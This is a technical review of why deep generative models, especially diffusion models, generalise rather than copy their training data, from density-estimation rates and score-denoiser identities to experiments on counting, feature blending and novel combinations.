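# The inductive bias of deep generative models in high-dimensional density estimation

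## Density estimation in high dimensions and the need for assumptions

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and then generates new examples from it. Systems that generate photographs, speech or text use such models. Learning a distribution from samples is called density estimation, and statisticians have worked on it since at least the 1950s, at first for a single variable. A photograph has thousands of variables or more, at least one per pixel, and a finite sample is far from enough to determine a distribution over so many. The model's output therefore depends heavily on the assumptions built into the learning algorithm, which are called its inductive bias.

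In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) describe the task as taking a training set D of n independent draws from an unknown distribution p and producing a distribution q close to p. The same algorithm has to work for many different p, so nobody can tune it to one answer in advance. For photographs, p is partly a fiction. Vastola (2025), in *Generalization through variance*, remarks that the smooth distribution behind CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, exists only in a "Platonic" sense. Theorists reason as if p existed, and experimenters use images held out from training as a substitute for it.

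A density is probability per unit volume. Some algorithms give a formula for the density q(x), while others only generate samples. Papamakarios (2019) points out in *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* that samples are enough for many purposes. However, learning only to sample is not statistically easier. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses* (2018) gives simple conditions under which the lower bounds on error for density estimation also apply to learning to sample.

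### The curse of dimensionality

The simplest density estimators count data points. A histogram with K bins along each axis has K^d bins in d dimensions, and the data have to fill them. In an example from Papamakarios, points are drawn uniformly from an eight-dimensional unit cube, and it takes at least a thousand trillion draws on average for one to land within 0.01 of a chosen location.

Rosenblatt (1956), in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function*, showed how fast the error of such counting falls in one dimension. The estimator takes the fraction of the n sample points that lie within a distance h of y and divides it by the window's width, 2h. Its squared bias is proportional to h^4, because a wider window includes places where the density differs more from its value at y. Its variance is proportional to 1/(nh), because a narrow window holds few points. The mean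 squared error is smallest when h shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/5), and it is then of order n^(-4/5).

In d dimensions the window catches a share of the data proportional to h^d, so the variance becomes 1/(nh^d) and the same compromise leaves n^(-4/(4+d)). For densities of smoothness β, roughly those with β bounded derivatives, the general rate is

n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

Charles Stone established in the early 1980s that no estimator beats this rate in the worst case. (Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*, quote it for the unsquared error, which halves the exponent.)

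For β = 2 and a 32 by 32 grey image, d = 1024 and the exponent is 4/1028, or 1/257. Halving the squared error then takes 2^257 (about 2 × 10^77) times as much data, compared with about 2.4 times as much in one dimension. Assuming more smoothness is not a practical remedy on its own, since matching the one-dimensional rate at d = 1024 would require β = 2048. The formula also leaves out constants that grow with d. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) includes them for kernel density estimators, which place a small bump of probability on every data point, and concludes that the error vanishes only if d grows very slowly with n.

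The results above apply to the hardest density to estimate at a given smoothness, and photographs may be far from the hardest. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) proves the same exponent for regression (predicting a number from input variables), except that d is the dimension of the set on which the inputs lie rather than the number of input variables. If images lie on a set with only a few dozen dimensions, the curse of dimensionality is much milder.

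Assuming local dependence also helps. Vandermeulen and colleagues assume that a pixel, once its surroundings are known, is independent of distant pixels, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10. The effective dimension then becomes a quantity r that they call graph resilience. It is the smallest number of rounds needed to empty a graph of neighbouring pixels when each round deletes one pixel from every connected piece. For a square image, r grows in proportion to the side length rather than the number of pixels. This makes the effective dimension much smaller, but still not small enough. Their unsquared error falls like n^(-1/(r+2)), so even with r as low as 32, halving the error takes 2^34 (about 17 billion) times as much data. Real networks need far less. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*,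 found that about 100,000 face images were enough for two networks with no training image in common to learn nearly the same distribution. Either the assumptions built into these networks are much stronger than this statistical form of locality, or face images are easier to learn for some other reason.

The same shortage of data appears when images are described by attributes instead of pixels. Zhao and colleagues use attributes such as the number of objects and their colours, shapes and positions. Twenty attributes with five possible values each make about 95 trillion combinations, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose the set has red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes. The data are compatible with yellow cubes existing or not, but the learned distribution must either include them or leave them out.

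### Why every density estimator has a bias

Rosenblatt also proved that no density estimator is unbiased, in the sense of giving the right density on average over repeated samples at every point and for every continuous density. If one did, its integral from a to b would be an unbiased estimate of the probability of that interval. But the only unbiased estimate of that probability that ignores the order of the data is the fraction of data points in the interval. This fraction jumps whenever an endpoint passes a data point, whereas the integral of a density changes continuously, so the two cannot be equal. In *Nonexistence of Informative Unbiased Estimators in Singular Problems*, Liu and Brown (1993) extended the result to a wide class of problems, including most of those whose best error rate is slower than n^(-1/2).

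Zhao and colleagues cite this tradition for the claim that "unbiased and consistent" density estimation is impossible, but that overstates its results. A consistent estimator converges to the truth as data accumulate, and kernel density estimators do that, although they are biased at every finite sample size. Shrinking the width of their kernels to zero removes the bias, but the estimate is then no longer a density. It becomes a set of spikes, one on each training point, and sampling from it returns only training examples.

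### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is a broader idea than statistical bias, which is a property of averages. Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins widened the definition to any factor that influences the choice, including consistency. The wider definition suits generative models better because the way an algorithm measures its fit to the data also shapes q. Under this definition, inductive bias is everything other than the data that determines which distribution the algorithm produces.

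We can write down the bias of a simple estimator. For example, maximum likelihood fits a Gaussian by setting its mean to the average of the training points and its covariance to their empirical covariance. These two formulas determine q for any D. The estimator assumes that the density has one peak, falls off symmetrically around it, and has no structure beyond correlations between pairs of variables. If the data form two equal, well-separated clusters, we can therefore predict without running the estimator that it will put its peak in the empty space between them.

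A deep network has no such formulas. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts millions of them in many small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples, and the output depends on all the parameters nonlinearly. Nobody can solve in general for where the steps end as a function of D. Researchers can still separate the sources of the bias:

- The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises.
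- The architecture fixes which functions the network can represent, and which of them come easily. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters at every position in an image.
- The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters, together with its step size (the learning rate), its batch size and the moment at which training stops.
- Network size, the number of parameters, matters relative to the number of training examples.

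These sources act together. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, write that the architecture determines a class of functions and the optimiser selects one of them. They sort the existing explanations of why diffusion models do not copy their training data into capacity, optimisation (which includes the objective) and architecture, and judge that the interactions remain poorly understood. Vastola adds two choices specific to diffusion models: how noise enters during training and how the sampler turns a learned function into images. Vastola also counts the arrangement of the training points, a property of the data that determines where the bias can act, since a model interpolates more readily among examples that lie close together than around an outlier.

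### How the main model families represent q

A network can output a number for every image, and exponentiating that number makes it positive. To be a density, it must also integrate to one over all possible images, and nobody can compute that integral in high dimensions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the main families of deep generative models as different ways around this problem. Several of them train by maximum likelihood, choosing parameters to maximise the average of log q(x) over the training set. With unlimited data, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is the average under p of log(p(x)/q(x)). The divergence is infinite if q gives zero density to a region where p has mass, so the objective pushes q to cover everything in the data.

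Autoregressive models put the variables, such as the pixels of an image, in an order and multiply the conditional probabilities of each variable given those before it. Each factor is a distribution over one variable and is simple to normalise, so the likelihood is exact and training maximises it directly. The model has to sample one variable at a time.

Normalising flows pass Gaussian noise through an invertible network. The density of an image x is the density of the noise that maps to it, multiplied by a factor that accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes volume there. Training maximises the exact likelihood, so every layer must be invertible and its volume factor must be quick to compute.

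Variational autoencoders (VAEs) are based on the assumption that each image is generated from a short hidden code. A decoder network maps codes to distributions over images, and an encoder network estimates the code from the image. Computing the likelihood would require summing over all codes, so training maximises a lower bound on it instead. This bound rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that deviate from a simple prior distribution.

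*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have no formula for the density q. A generator network turns random noise into images, and q is the distribution of those images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from training images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The paper proves that, against a perfect discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence. In practice the two networks are updated alternately in small steps and neither is ever perfect, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the training.

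A diffusion model uses a network trained to remove noise from images by minimising the squared error. The noise added to the training images ranges from slight to so strong that nothing of the image remains. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Together, these steps implicitly define the distribution q.

### Scores and denoisers

The connection between removing noise and estimating a density is exact. Let x be a clean image and let y = x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The noisy images have a density p_σ(y), which is a blurred version of p. Its score is the gradient of log p_σ(y), the direction in which a small change to y raises the log-density fastest. A denoiser is a function that estimates x from y, and the denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns E[x|y], the average clean image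 given the noisy one. Kadkhodaie and colleagues credit Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961) with the identity that links the two:

score(y) = (E[x|y] - y)/σ².

The identity follows from the gradient of a Gaussian. The density p_σ(y) is an average, over clean images x, of a Gaussian bump centred on x. The gradient of each bump with respect to y is the bump times (x - y)/σ². Dividing the averaged gradient by p_σ(y) gives the average of (x - y)/σ² over clean images, each weighted by its probability given y, which is the right-hand side.

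As a simple example of the identity, let x be +1 or -1 with equal probability. The best denoiser is then tanh(y/σ²). At y = 0.5 with σ = 1, it returns 0.46 because the noise is too strong to tell which point y came from, and the score is close to zero. With σ = 0.5, it returns 0.96 and the score is about 1.9, pointing towards +1. As the noise shrinks, following the score leads to one of the two points.

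Learning q is thus a set of regression problems, one for each noise level. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that the KL divergence from p to q is at most the denoiser's excess squared error over the best possible denoiser, integrated over all noise levels with weight σ^(-3). A perfect denoiser at every level would therefore give exactly p. The network should learn the population score, which is the score of the distribution of noisy draws from p, but its training objective is minimized by the empirical score, which is the score of the distribution of noisy copies of the n training images.

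### Novelty, fidelity and the senses of "generalisation"

Marion and Wu distinguish two requirements for a generative model: novelty, meaning that its samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity, meaning that they follow the true distribution. A model that outputs random noise meets only the first requirement, while one that reproduces its training set meets only the second.

For images the customary measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They ran real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a pretrained image classifier, and recorded the activity of a late layer. Each set then has a mean m and a covariance matrix C of these features, and treating both sets as Gaussian gives the distance

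‖m₁ - m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ - 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. The number rose steadily as Heusel and colleagues blurred, swirled or blacked out parts of face images, though it has blind spots, copying among them.

A second pair of terms, model variance and model bias, describes the learning algorithm rather than the samples. Model variance is how much q changes when another sample from the same source replaces the training set. Model bias is how far q stays from p even when model variance is negligible. One can measure the variance without knowing p by training two models on separate halves of the data and comparing them. Measuring the bias requires knowing p, or at least the best denoiser for it, and nobody knows either for photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues use the visual quality of samples as a rough indicator of bias, but warn that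 good-looking images do not guarantee that it is low.

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for several of these things. Marion and Wu use it to mean novelty and fidelity together. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define it as near-zero model variance, whatever the bias. Vastola asks how far the learned distribution departs from the training set and in what way, and Zhao and colleagues use the word for the process of getting from D to q. The same model can generalise by one definition and fail to by another. A Gaussian fitted to a very large set of photographs has almost no model variance and never reproduces a training image, so it generalises by Kadkhodaie and colleagues' definition. It fails by Marion and Wu's definition because its samples are cloudy textures with no recognisable objects.

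## Why a perfect fit to the training objective only copies the data

The true distribution p is unknown, so training can only measure how well q fits the training set. If nothing restricts q, the best q reproduces the training set. This holds for both likelihood and denoising, although the arguments differ.

### Maximum likelihood without restrictions

Suppose the data are discrete, such as pixels with 256 possible values, and the n training images are all different. The training distribution gives each of these images probability 1/n. Any other distribution q has a lower average log-likelihood on the training images, and the difference is the KL divergence from the training distribution to q. Maximum likelihood over all possible distributions therefore returns the training distribution, and sampling from it draws training images at random. An ideal GAN has the same optimum, because the Jensen–Shannon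 divergence between the training distribution and q is zero only when they are equal.

With continuous data, no density maximises the likelihood. Suppose the density is an average of Gaussian bumps of width s, one on each of n training points in d dimensions. Its value at each training point is at least 1/n times the peak height of a bump, which grows like s^(-d) as the bumps narrow. The likelihood therefore has no upper limit, and the density approaches a set of spikes at the training points. *Shape-Constrained Density Estimation via Optimal Transport* (2017) calls this the "Dirac catastrophe" and credits Grenander with the first remedy, in 1956, which was to allow only monotone densities. Geman and Hwang (1982), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation by the Method of Sieves*, proposed the more general remedy of maximising over a restricted family of densities and loosening the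 restriction as the sample grows.

A neural network is also a restricted family, but the restriction can be too weak to help. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that a VAE with Gaussian outputs can have unbounded likelihood even when its decoder has a single hidden unit. Their construction fixes the output mean at one training image for every code. For codes on one side of a plane, the output variance shrinks to zero and the density at that image goes to infinity. On the other side, the variance stays near one, so the remaining images keep some density. The likelihood therefore grows without bound even though the model is centered on only one image and does not copy the rest of the training set. A lower limit on the output variance makes the likelihood bounded. The unrestricted mixture of such Gaussians with the highest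 likelihood then has at most n components for n training images, and if the limit is small compared with the distances between images, their centers lie almost exactly on the training images.

### The best denoiser for a finite training set

For a diffusion model the optimum is an explicit formula. At noise level σ, the training loss of a denoiser D is the average of ‖D(x_i + noise) - x_i‖² over the training images x_i and over the noise. A given noisy image y could have come from any of the training images. The probability that it came from x_i is

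w_i(y) = exp(-‖y - x_i‖²/(2σ²)) / Σ_j exp(-‖y - x_j‖²/(2σ²)).

These weights sum to one, and the formula is an instance of what machine learning calls a softmax. If D can take any value at y regardless of its values elsewhere, we can minimise the loss separately at every y. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted mean

D(y) = Σ_i w_i(y) x_i.

Inserting this into the identity between denoisers and scores gives the empirical score:

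score(y) = Σ_i w_i(y) (x_i - y)/σ².

Each training image pulls y towards itself in proportion to its distance and its weight. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) states the same result for processes that also shrink the images as they add noise. The loss has a unique minimum, as *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so the loss determines D across the whole space, not just near the training images.

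A sampler that follows this score exactly reverses the process that added noise to the training set, so it must end on the training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that positive feedback takes each sample there. When y moves closer to x_i, the weight w_i rises, which strengthens the pull towards x_i relative to the other pulls and brings y closer still. Falling noise strengthens the effect, because the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference in squared distances divided by 2σ², so a slightly larger weight at high noise becomes a dominant one at low noise. As σ goes to zero, the denoiser returns the nearest training image, and *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that the optimal model "always replicates training data".

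### Two training points on a line

The earlier example shows this feedback if we treat the points -1 and +1 as a training set. The weight of +1 is 1/(1 + exp(-2y/σ²)), and the best denoiser, tanh(y/σ²), is the weight of +1 minus the weight of -1. For a sample at y = 0.2 with σ = 1, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40 and the denoiser returns about 0.20, so there is almost no force on the sample. When σ = 0.3, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 and the denoiser returns about 0.98, so the sample moves toward +1.

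The behaviour changes at σ = 1. For y near zero, tanh(y/σ²) is approximately y/σ². When σ is above 1, this value is closer to zero than y is, so the score pulls the sample towards zero. When σ is below 1, the value is farther from zero than y is, so zero becomes unstable and a stable point appears on each side of it, where y = tanh(y/σ²). These points are at about ±0.70 when σ = 0.9 and ±0.999 when σ = 0.5.

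*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses these two points for a process that also shrinks the data towards zero. During generation the points move back outwards, and the middle becomes unstable as they pass ±0.64. Each sample then becomes trapped on one side, and the random noise around that moment almost entirely determines which. Noise has little lasting effect earlier, when the sample returns to the middle, or later, when it returns to the nearest resting point.

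Whether a sample at 0.2 should move to +1 depends on p. Suppose the two training points were drawn from a standard Gaussian. The best denoiser for that distribution is y/(1 + σ²), which returns 0.18 at y = 0.2 and σ = 0.3. The sample barely moves and remains a new value between the two training points. However, this denoiser's mean squared error on the training objective at σ = 0.3 is 0.083, compared with 0.0013 for the tanh denoiser. Minimising the loss completely would therefore give the tanh denoiser instead of the best one for p.

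The same calculation applies to two images in any number of dimensions. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that, for two opposite prototypes, the instability lies along the line that joins them. Without shrinkage, it sets in when σ falls to half the distance between the images. Suppose two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values each, differ by 0.5 in a typical value. Half the distance between them is about 13.9, so the middle becomes unstable while the noise is still almost 28 times as large as the difference in any typical value. This happens at such high noise because each value gives only a little information about which image is underneath, but the information from thousands of values adds up.

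### How much data it would take to avoid copying

More training images should help, since a noisy image is then compatible with many of them and their weighted mean approximates the mean over the true distribution. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated how much this helps when a model follows the exact empirical score and both n and d are large. Generation begins as a random walk. The sample then settles into a broad class, such as horses or cars, and later "collapses" onto one training image. Until the collapse, the noisy training set approximates the noisy true distribution well if n is large enough. Afterwards, the noisy training set splits into lumps, one around each training image.

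Biroli and colleagues solved the case in which the data come from two Gaussian clusters with variance v in every variable. Converted to the noise levels used here, their formula puts the collapse at

σ² = v/(n^(2/d) - 1).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. For Gaussian data with the same n and d, the collapse would come when the noise is still about 12 times the standard deviation of the data. Delaying it until the noise has fallen to the standard deviation would take 2^(d/2) images, or about 10^462, and delaying it until the noise is a tenth of the standard deviation would take about 10^3079. Even then, the sampler would end on a copy if it ran to zero noise. More data can only postpone the collapse until the remaining noise no longer matters, and this requires n to grow exponentially with d.

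The exponential dependence on d comes from how volumes scale. In high dimensions, the noisy versions of one training image fill a ball whose radius grows with σ. At low noise, the n balls are separate and cover only a tiny part of the region where noisy images from p lie. The collapse happens at the noise level where their combined volume equals the volume of that region. Both volumes depend exponentially on d, so n must too. This argument does not require Gaussian clusters, and Biroli and colleagues use it to estimate the collapse for real images from the entropy of the noisy data. Their derivation has a theoretical-physics level of rigour.

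*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) proves, for nearly arbitrary data distributions in the limit of large n and d, that copying begins when the mutual information between the noisy and the clean image (how much one reveals about the other) exceeds log n. Picking out one image among 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so a noisy image that carries more than this about its original identifies it. Doubling the training set raises the threshold by only one bit, whereas every additional independent pixel adds information. For independent Gaussian pixels, the criterion reproduces the formula above.

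Real pixels are far from independent, so the figures for CIFAR-10 are too pessimistic. If images had only 30 effective dimensions, about 33,000 images would delay the collapse until the noise equalled the standard deviation. Delaying it to a tenth of that level would still take about 10^30 images. Hunt and colleagues also cite many experiments in which models that use the empirical score fail to generalise on data of realistic dimension. Low dimensionality alone is therefore unlikely to make these models generalise.

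Biroli and colleagues tested the theory on U-Nets trained with small sets of photographs. They used 2,000 ImageNet images of pandas and seashores, at two resolutions, and 200 images from LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects. They stopped generation partway, duplicated the unfinished image, and let both copies continue with independent noise. The noise level below which the two copies ended on the same training image agreed well with the entropy estimate. The training sets had to be this small because, with more images, the networks could not reproduce the empirical score at low noise. The experiment supports the theory for networks close to the optimum, but suggests that networks can easily fall short of it. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages, under the same criteria, in models of discrete data.

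In practice, models stop copying at ordinary sample sizes. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) notes that copying disappears long before n becomes exponentially large in d. The networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues stopped copying with about 100,000 training faces, far fewer than the numbers above, so they cannot have learned the empirical score.

### Why an exact fit can be harmless in supervised learning

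In supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels from inputs, fitting the training data exactly need not do any harm. Marion and Wu recall that deep networks can fit even random labels perfectly, yet predict well when trained on the true ones. The theory of benign overfitting explains how a model can reproduce noisy training labels exactly and still be accurate on new inputs. The loss depends on the network's output only at the n training inputs, so infinitely many functions fit the data exactly. Training may find one that predicts well between those inputs, with wrong labels affecting its predictions only in small neighbourhoods.

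The denoising loss leaves no such freedom, because it depends on the output everywhere and only one function minimises it. Marion and Wu point out that this loss cannot fall to zero, since the noise is continuous. The same noisy image can arise from different training images, and no single output is right for all of them. In the two-point example, the best possible denoiser has an expected squared error of 0.96 at y = 0.2 and σ = 1, compared with a data variance of 1. A model can therefore copy the training data perfectly and still have a high training loss at some noise levels.

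A diffusion model's training objective has only one perfect fit, which copies the training data, whereas in supervised learning inductive bias can choose among many. In a diffusion model, the bias therefore helps only if it keeps the network from reaching that fit. In high dimensions, no one could collect enough data for a network to both fit the objective exactly and generalise. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that all originality in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to learn the empirical score.

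Most ways of missing the optimum would not help a network generalise. For example, a network that returned the average training image for every input would miss the optimum and generate nothing recognisable. A useful failure has to remove the dependence on individual training images while keeping what they share with the rest of the distribution. A network may be unable to represent the empirical score because each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. Training may also end before the network reaches that score, or the network may learn a smoothed version of it. An explanation of generalisation has to identify which of these failures occur in trained networks and why they leave a score close to that of the true distribution.

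## Probing models with designed training sets

A trained network does not reach the optimum of its training objective, and how it falls short determines what it generates. Zhao and colleagues investigate this by treating the learning algorithm as a black box. They train models on synthetic images whose content they control and measure what the models generate. The method comes from cognitive psychology, where experimenters vary one property of a stimulus, such as the number of dots, and record the response.

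### The framework

Nobody can compare p and q directly over all possible images, so Zhao and colleagues compare them through a few features. A feature is a function that maps an image to a value, such as the number of objects in it. Applying the function to the training images gives a distribution p(z) over feature values, and applying it to the generated images gives q(z). FID's features have no such plain meaning, so FID can show that two sets of images differ without showing how.

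The design also rules out sampling error as the cause of any mismatch between p(z) and q(z). In these experiments p(z) covers at most 500 values, while the training sets contain 100,000 to a million images. The frequency of each feature value in the training set therefore matches p(z) almost exactly, so if q(z) is different, the difference comes from the algorithm.

There are four kinds of image:

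- Dots: a number of non-overlapping dots with random colours and positions.
- CLEVR: rendered scenes of simple solids, such as cubes and cylinders, in various colours.
- Pies: a coloured disc on a white background. Its size, its position and the share of its area that is red are the features.
- Three-digit MNIST: three handwritten digits in a row. The number from 000 to 999 is the feature, and the handwriting varies.

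Zhao and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected versions of a VAE and a WGAN-GP, a variant of the GAN in which the discriminator estimates how far probability mass would have to move to turn q into p. A fully connected network links every unit to every unit of the next layer, so its structure doesn't indicate which pixels are neighbours. The fully connected WGAN-GP also started from binary instead of Gaussian noise, and the fully connected VAE had a learning rate 50 times as high as the convolutional one. Algorithms measured colour, size and position in the generated images, while three people counted the objects and judged their shapes.

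### One feature at a time

In the simplest experiment, a feature has the same value in every training image. After training on hundreds of thousands of images with exactly six dots, the model generated images with four to nine dots. The distribution was centred on the number in the training images, with a slight excess on the high side, and was wider when that number was larger. The same pattern appeared with CLEVR scenes. Monkeys that judge whether two displays contain the same number of items make errors with a similar distribution.

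For the pies, the generated share of red followed a bell curve around the training value, and the curve was narrower at 10% and 90% than in between. Zhao and colleagues relate this to Weber's law, that people perceive relative rather than absolute differences. The law fits the narrow curve at 10%, but at 90% it predicts the widest curve, unless one applies it to the part that is not red. The comparison with human perception is therefore weaker here than for counting. The generated discs matched the training size and position much more precisely, with a slight tendency to be larger.

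The next experiment uses several values. Let h_k(z) be the distribution that the model generates after training on the value z_k alone. If a share p_k of the training images has the value z_k, the model generates approximately

q(z) = Σ_k p_k h_k(z).

Zhao and colleagues call this the convolution effect because a linear filter in signal processing also responds to a sum of inputs with the sum of its responses to each input. When half the pies in the training set were 30% red and half were 90% red, the formula closely predicted the model's output.

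The formula failed when the two values were 30% and 40%. The model then generated pies that were most often about 35% red, although no training image was. The formula allows a single peak, since two equal bell curves ten points apart merge into one hump if each has a standard deviation of at least five points. But the variance of that hump would be the variance of one curve plus 25, and the generated distribution was more concentrated than that. Psychologists call a similar effect prototype enhancement. People who have studied a set of similar examples accept the average of the set as a member more readily than the examples they saw.

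To find out whether features affect each other, Zhao and colleagues fixed three values of one feature and let the others take between one and 50 random values. The distribution of the fixed feature hardly changed, though it became slightly wider as the others varied more, and some neighbouring peaks began to merge.

### New combinations of familiar values

The pies have five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, which makes 2,025 combinations. Zhao and colleagues randomly selected 10 to 400 of these combinations for the training set. They chose between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 three-digit numbers.

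They scored the results with precision and recall, defined on combinations instead of images. Recall is the proportion of training combinations that the model also generates. Precision is the proportion of generated combinations that were in the training set. A combination counts as generated if its probability is at least a tenth of what each training combination would have under a uniform distribution. With 100 training combinations, for example, it must make up at least 0.1% of the samples. This threshold excludes most measurement errors, such as a digit that the automatic classifier mislabels.

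Recall was close to perfect throughout, so the models left out almost nothing. Precision fell as the number of training combinations grew. The models reproduced 10 or 20 combinations almost exactly, but when trained on about 100, they also generated many new ones. A hundred combinations are only 5% of the possible pies and 10% of the possible numbers.

A model that fit the training objective perfectly would have a precision of one. In these experiments, the distribution p excludes the withheld combinations by construction, so samples that show them are novel but lack fidelity. If the combinations were missing from the training set only by chance, generating them would be a success.

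Limited capacity does not explain the new combinations. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical curves, and halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference. By contrast, whether a diffusion model copies individual images does depend on its size. In a blog post about the work, Zhao and colleagues add that a network trained as a classifier learned perfectly which combinations were in the training set. Networks can evidently represent the boundary between seen and unseen combinations, but generative training does not make them learn it.

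One experiment used pairs of CLEVR objects, with four shape pairs and four colour pairs in the smaller version and nine of each in the larger. In the smaller version, a torus with a cone appeared in only one colour pair in training, and the model rarely generated it in any other. In the larger version, a cone with a cylinder appeared in two colour pairs in training, but the model generated it in all nine about equally often. The total frequency of that shape pair stayed roughly the same as in training, so the probability of the new colourings came from the familiar ones.

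### What the black-box results leave open

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper called its lack of a hypothesis to explain the observations a fundamental weakness, and the paper itself lists the "key ingredient" behind them as an open question. The experiments do rule out some explanations. GANs and VAEs gave similar results, so the patterns are not specific to either objective. Fully connected networks also generated new combinations of pie features, so convolution is not necessary for this. That limits how much one can explain with the theory that convolutional networks assemble new images from patches of different training images.

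The evidence that the models behave similarly comes from only four set-ups, however, and another reviewer noted a visible gap in precision between the GAN and the VAE. The same reviewer asked how much of the spread in features such as the share of red was measurement error. Blurred edges between colours could add to this error, because the measurement classes each pixel as red or not red. The objection does not apply to the number of dots, which people counted. Zhao and colleagues also concede that they examined only a few features, whereas photographs vary in thousands.

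Their models predate current diffusion models. None of the later studies below repeats the pie or three-digit experiments with a diffusion model, but together they test counting, nearby values, marginal frequencies and new combinations. They report no direct counterpart to the convolution formula or to the narrow curves at 10% and 90% red.

### Counting in diffusion models

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest retest of the dot experiment. Two of its training sets, one of flat shapes and one of rendered household objects, have 30,000 images each, with at most one object of each kind per image. The third has 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. The percentages are the share of generated images with a wrong count, such as two apples or six fingers.

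| Training set | Random sampler, 1,000 steps | Fast samplers, 25 to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.6% | 2.2–3.8% |
| Household objects | 5.0% | 7.9–10.0% |
| Hands | 10.8% | 13.0–16.0% |

Diffusion models therefore still generate counts that never occur in training, though seldom for simple shapes. Part of the error comes from sampling, since the same network does better with the slower sampler. The hands are most similar to the six dots because every training image has the same count, but the hand set is much smaller than the others. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate each hand together with a mask of its outline, wrong counts with the fast samplers fell to between 9.7% and 11.4%, although FID got worse.

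Later models also show a larger spread at larger numbers. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three text-to-image models with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters on images of 1 to 50 objects. Even with 500,000 training images, fewer than 23% of the generated images had exactly the requested number. For the largest model, trained on 100,000 images, the average error was 0.3 objects for requests of up to 10 and 7 objects for requests above 30. The random noise from which generation starts strongly influenced the number of objects. Some noise patterns led to similar numbers whatever the prompt specified, and noise that already contained a suitable layout raised accuracy from 20% to 85%.

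They conclude that the limitation is inherent to diffusion models, but their fine-tuning adjusted only small matrices added to each network. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller diffusion models from scratch on images of one to ten spheres. With 2,000 images, the models counted almost perfectly because they had memorised the training set. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 images, when the models could no longer memorise but had not yet learned to count, and recovered at 100,000. At the intermediate sizes, accuracy rose early in training and then fell, starting with the largest counts, even though the training loss kept improving. Restricting the spheres to cells of a grid raised accuracy at every training-set size, so the variety of possible arrangements accounts for much of the difficulty.

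### Nearby values, frequencies and independence

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, tested how a diffusion model handles nearby modes in one-dimensional data. They trained it on 50,000 points drawn from three Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then generated 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between the Gaussians, where p is practically zero. Moving the third Gaussian from 3 to 4 made such samples much rarer between it and the second. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 Gaussians, such samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

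The effect of distance seen with the pies also appears in diffusion models, but the merging is much weaker. The three peaks stay separate with a few samples between them, whereas the GANs and VAEs most often generated the average. These in-between samples appear because the true score changes abruptly between two Gaussians and the network learns a smoother version of it. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score with the same sampler, no samples landed in the gaps.

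They propose the same explanation for images with the wrong number of shapes. In the internal representation of a U-Net trained on simple shapes, images with two squares lay between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Gaussians because it comes from a two-dimensional projection of the representation, which can distort distances.

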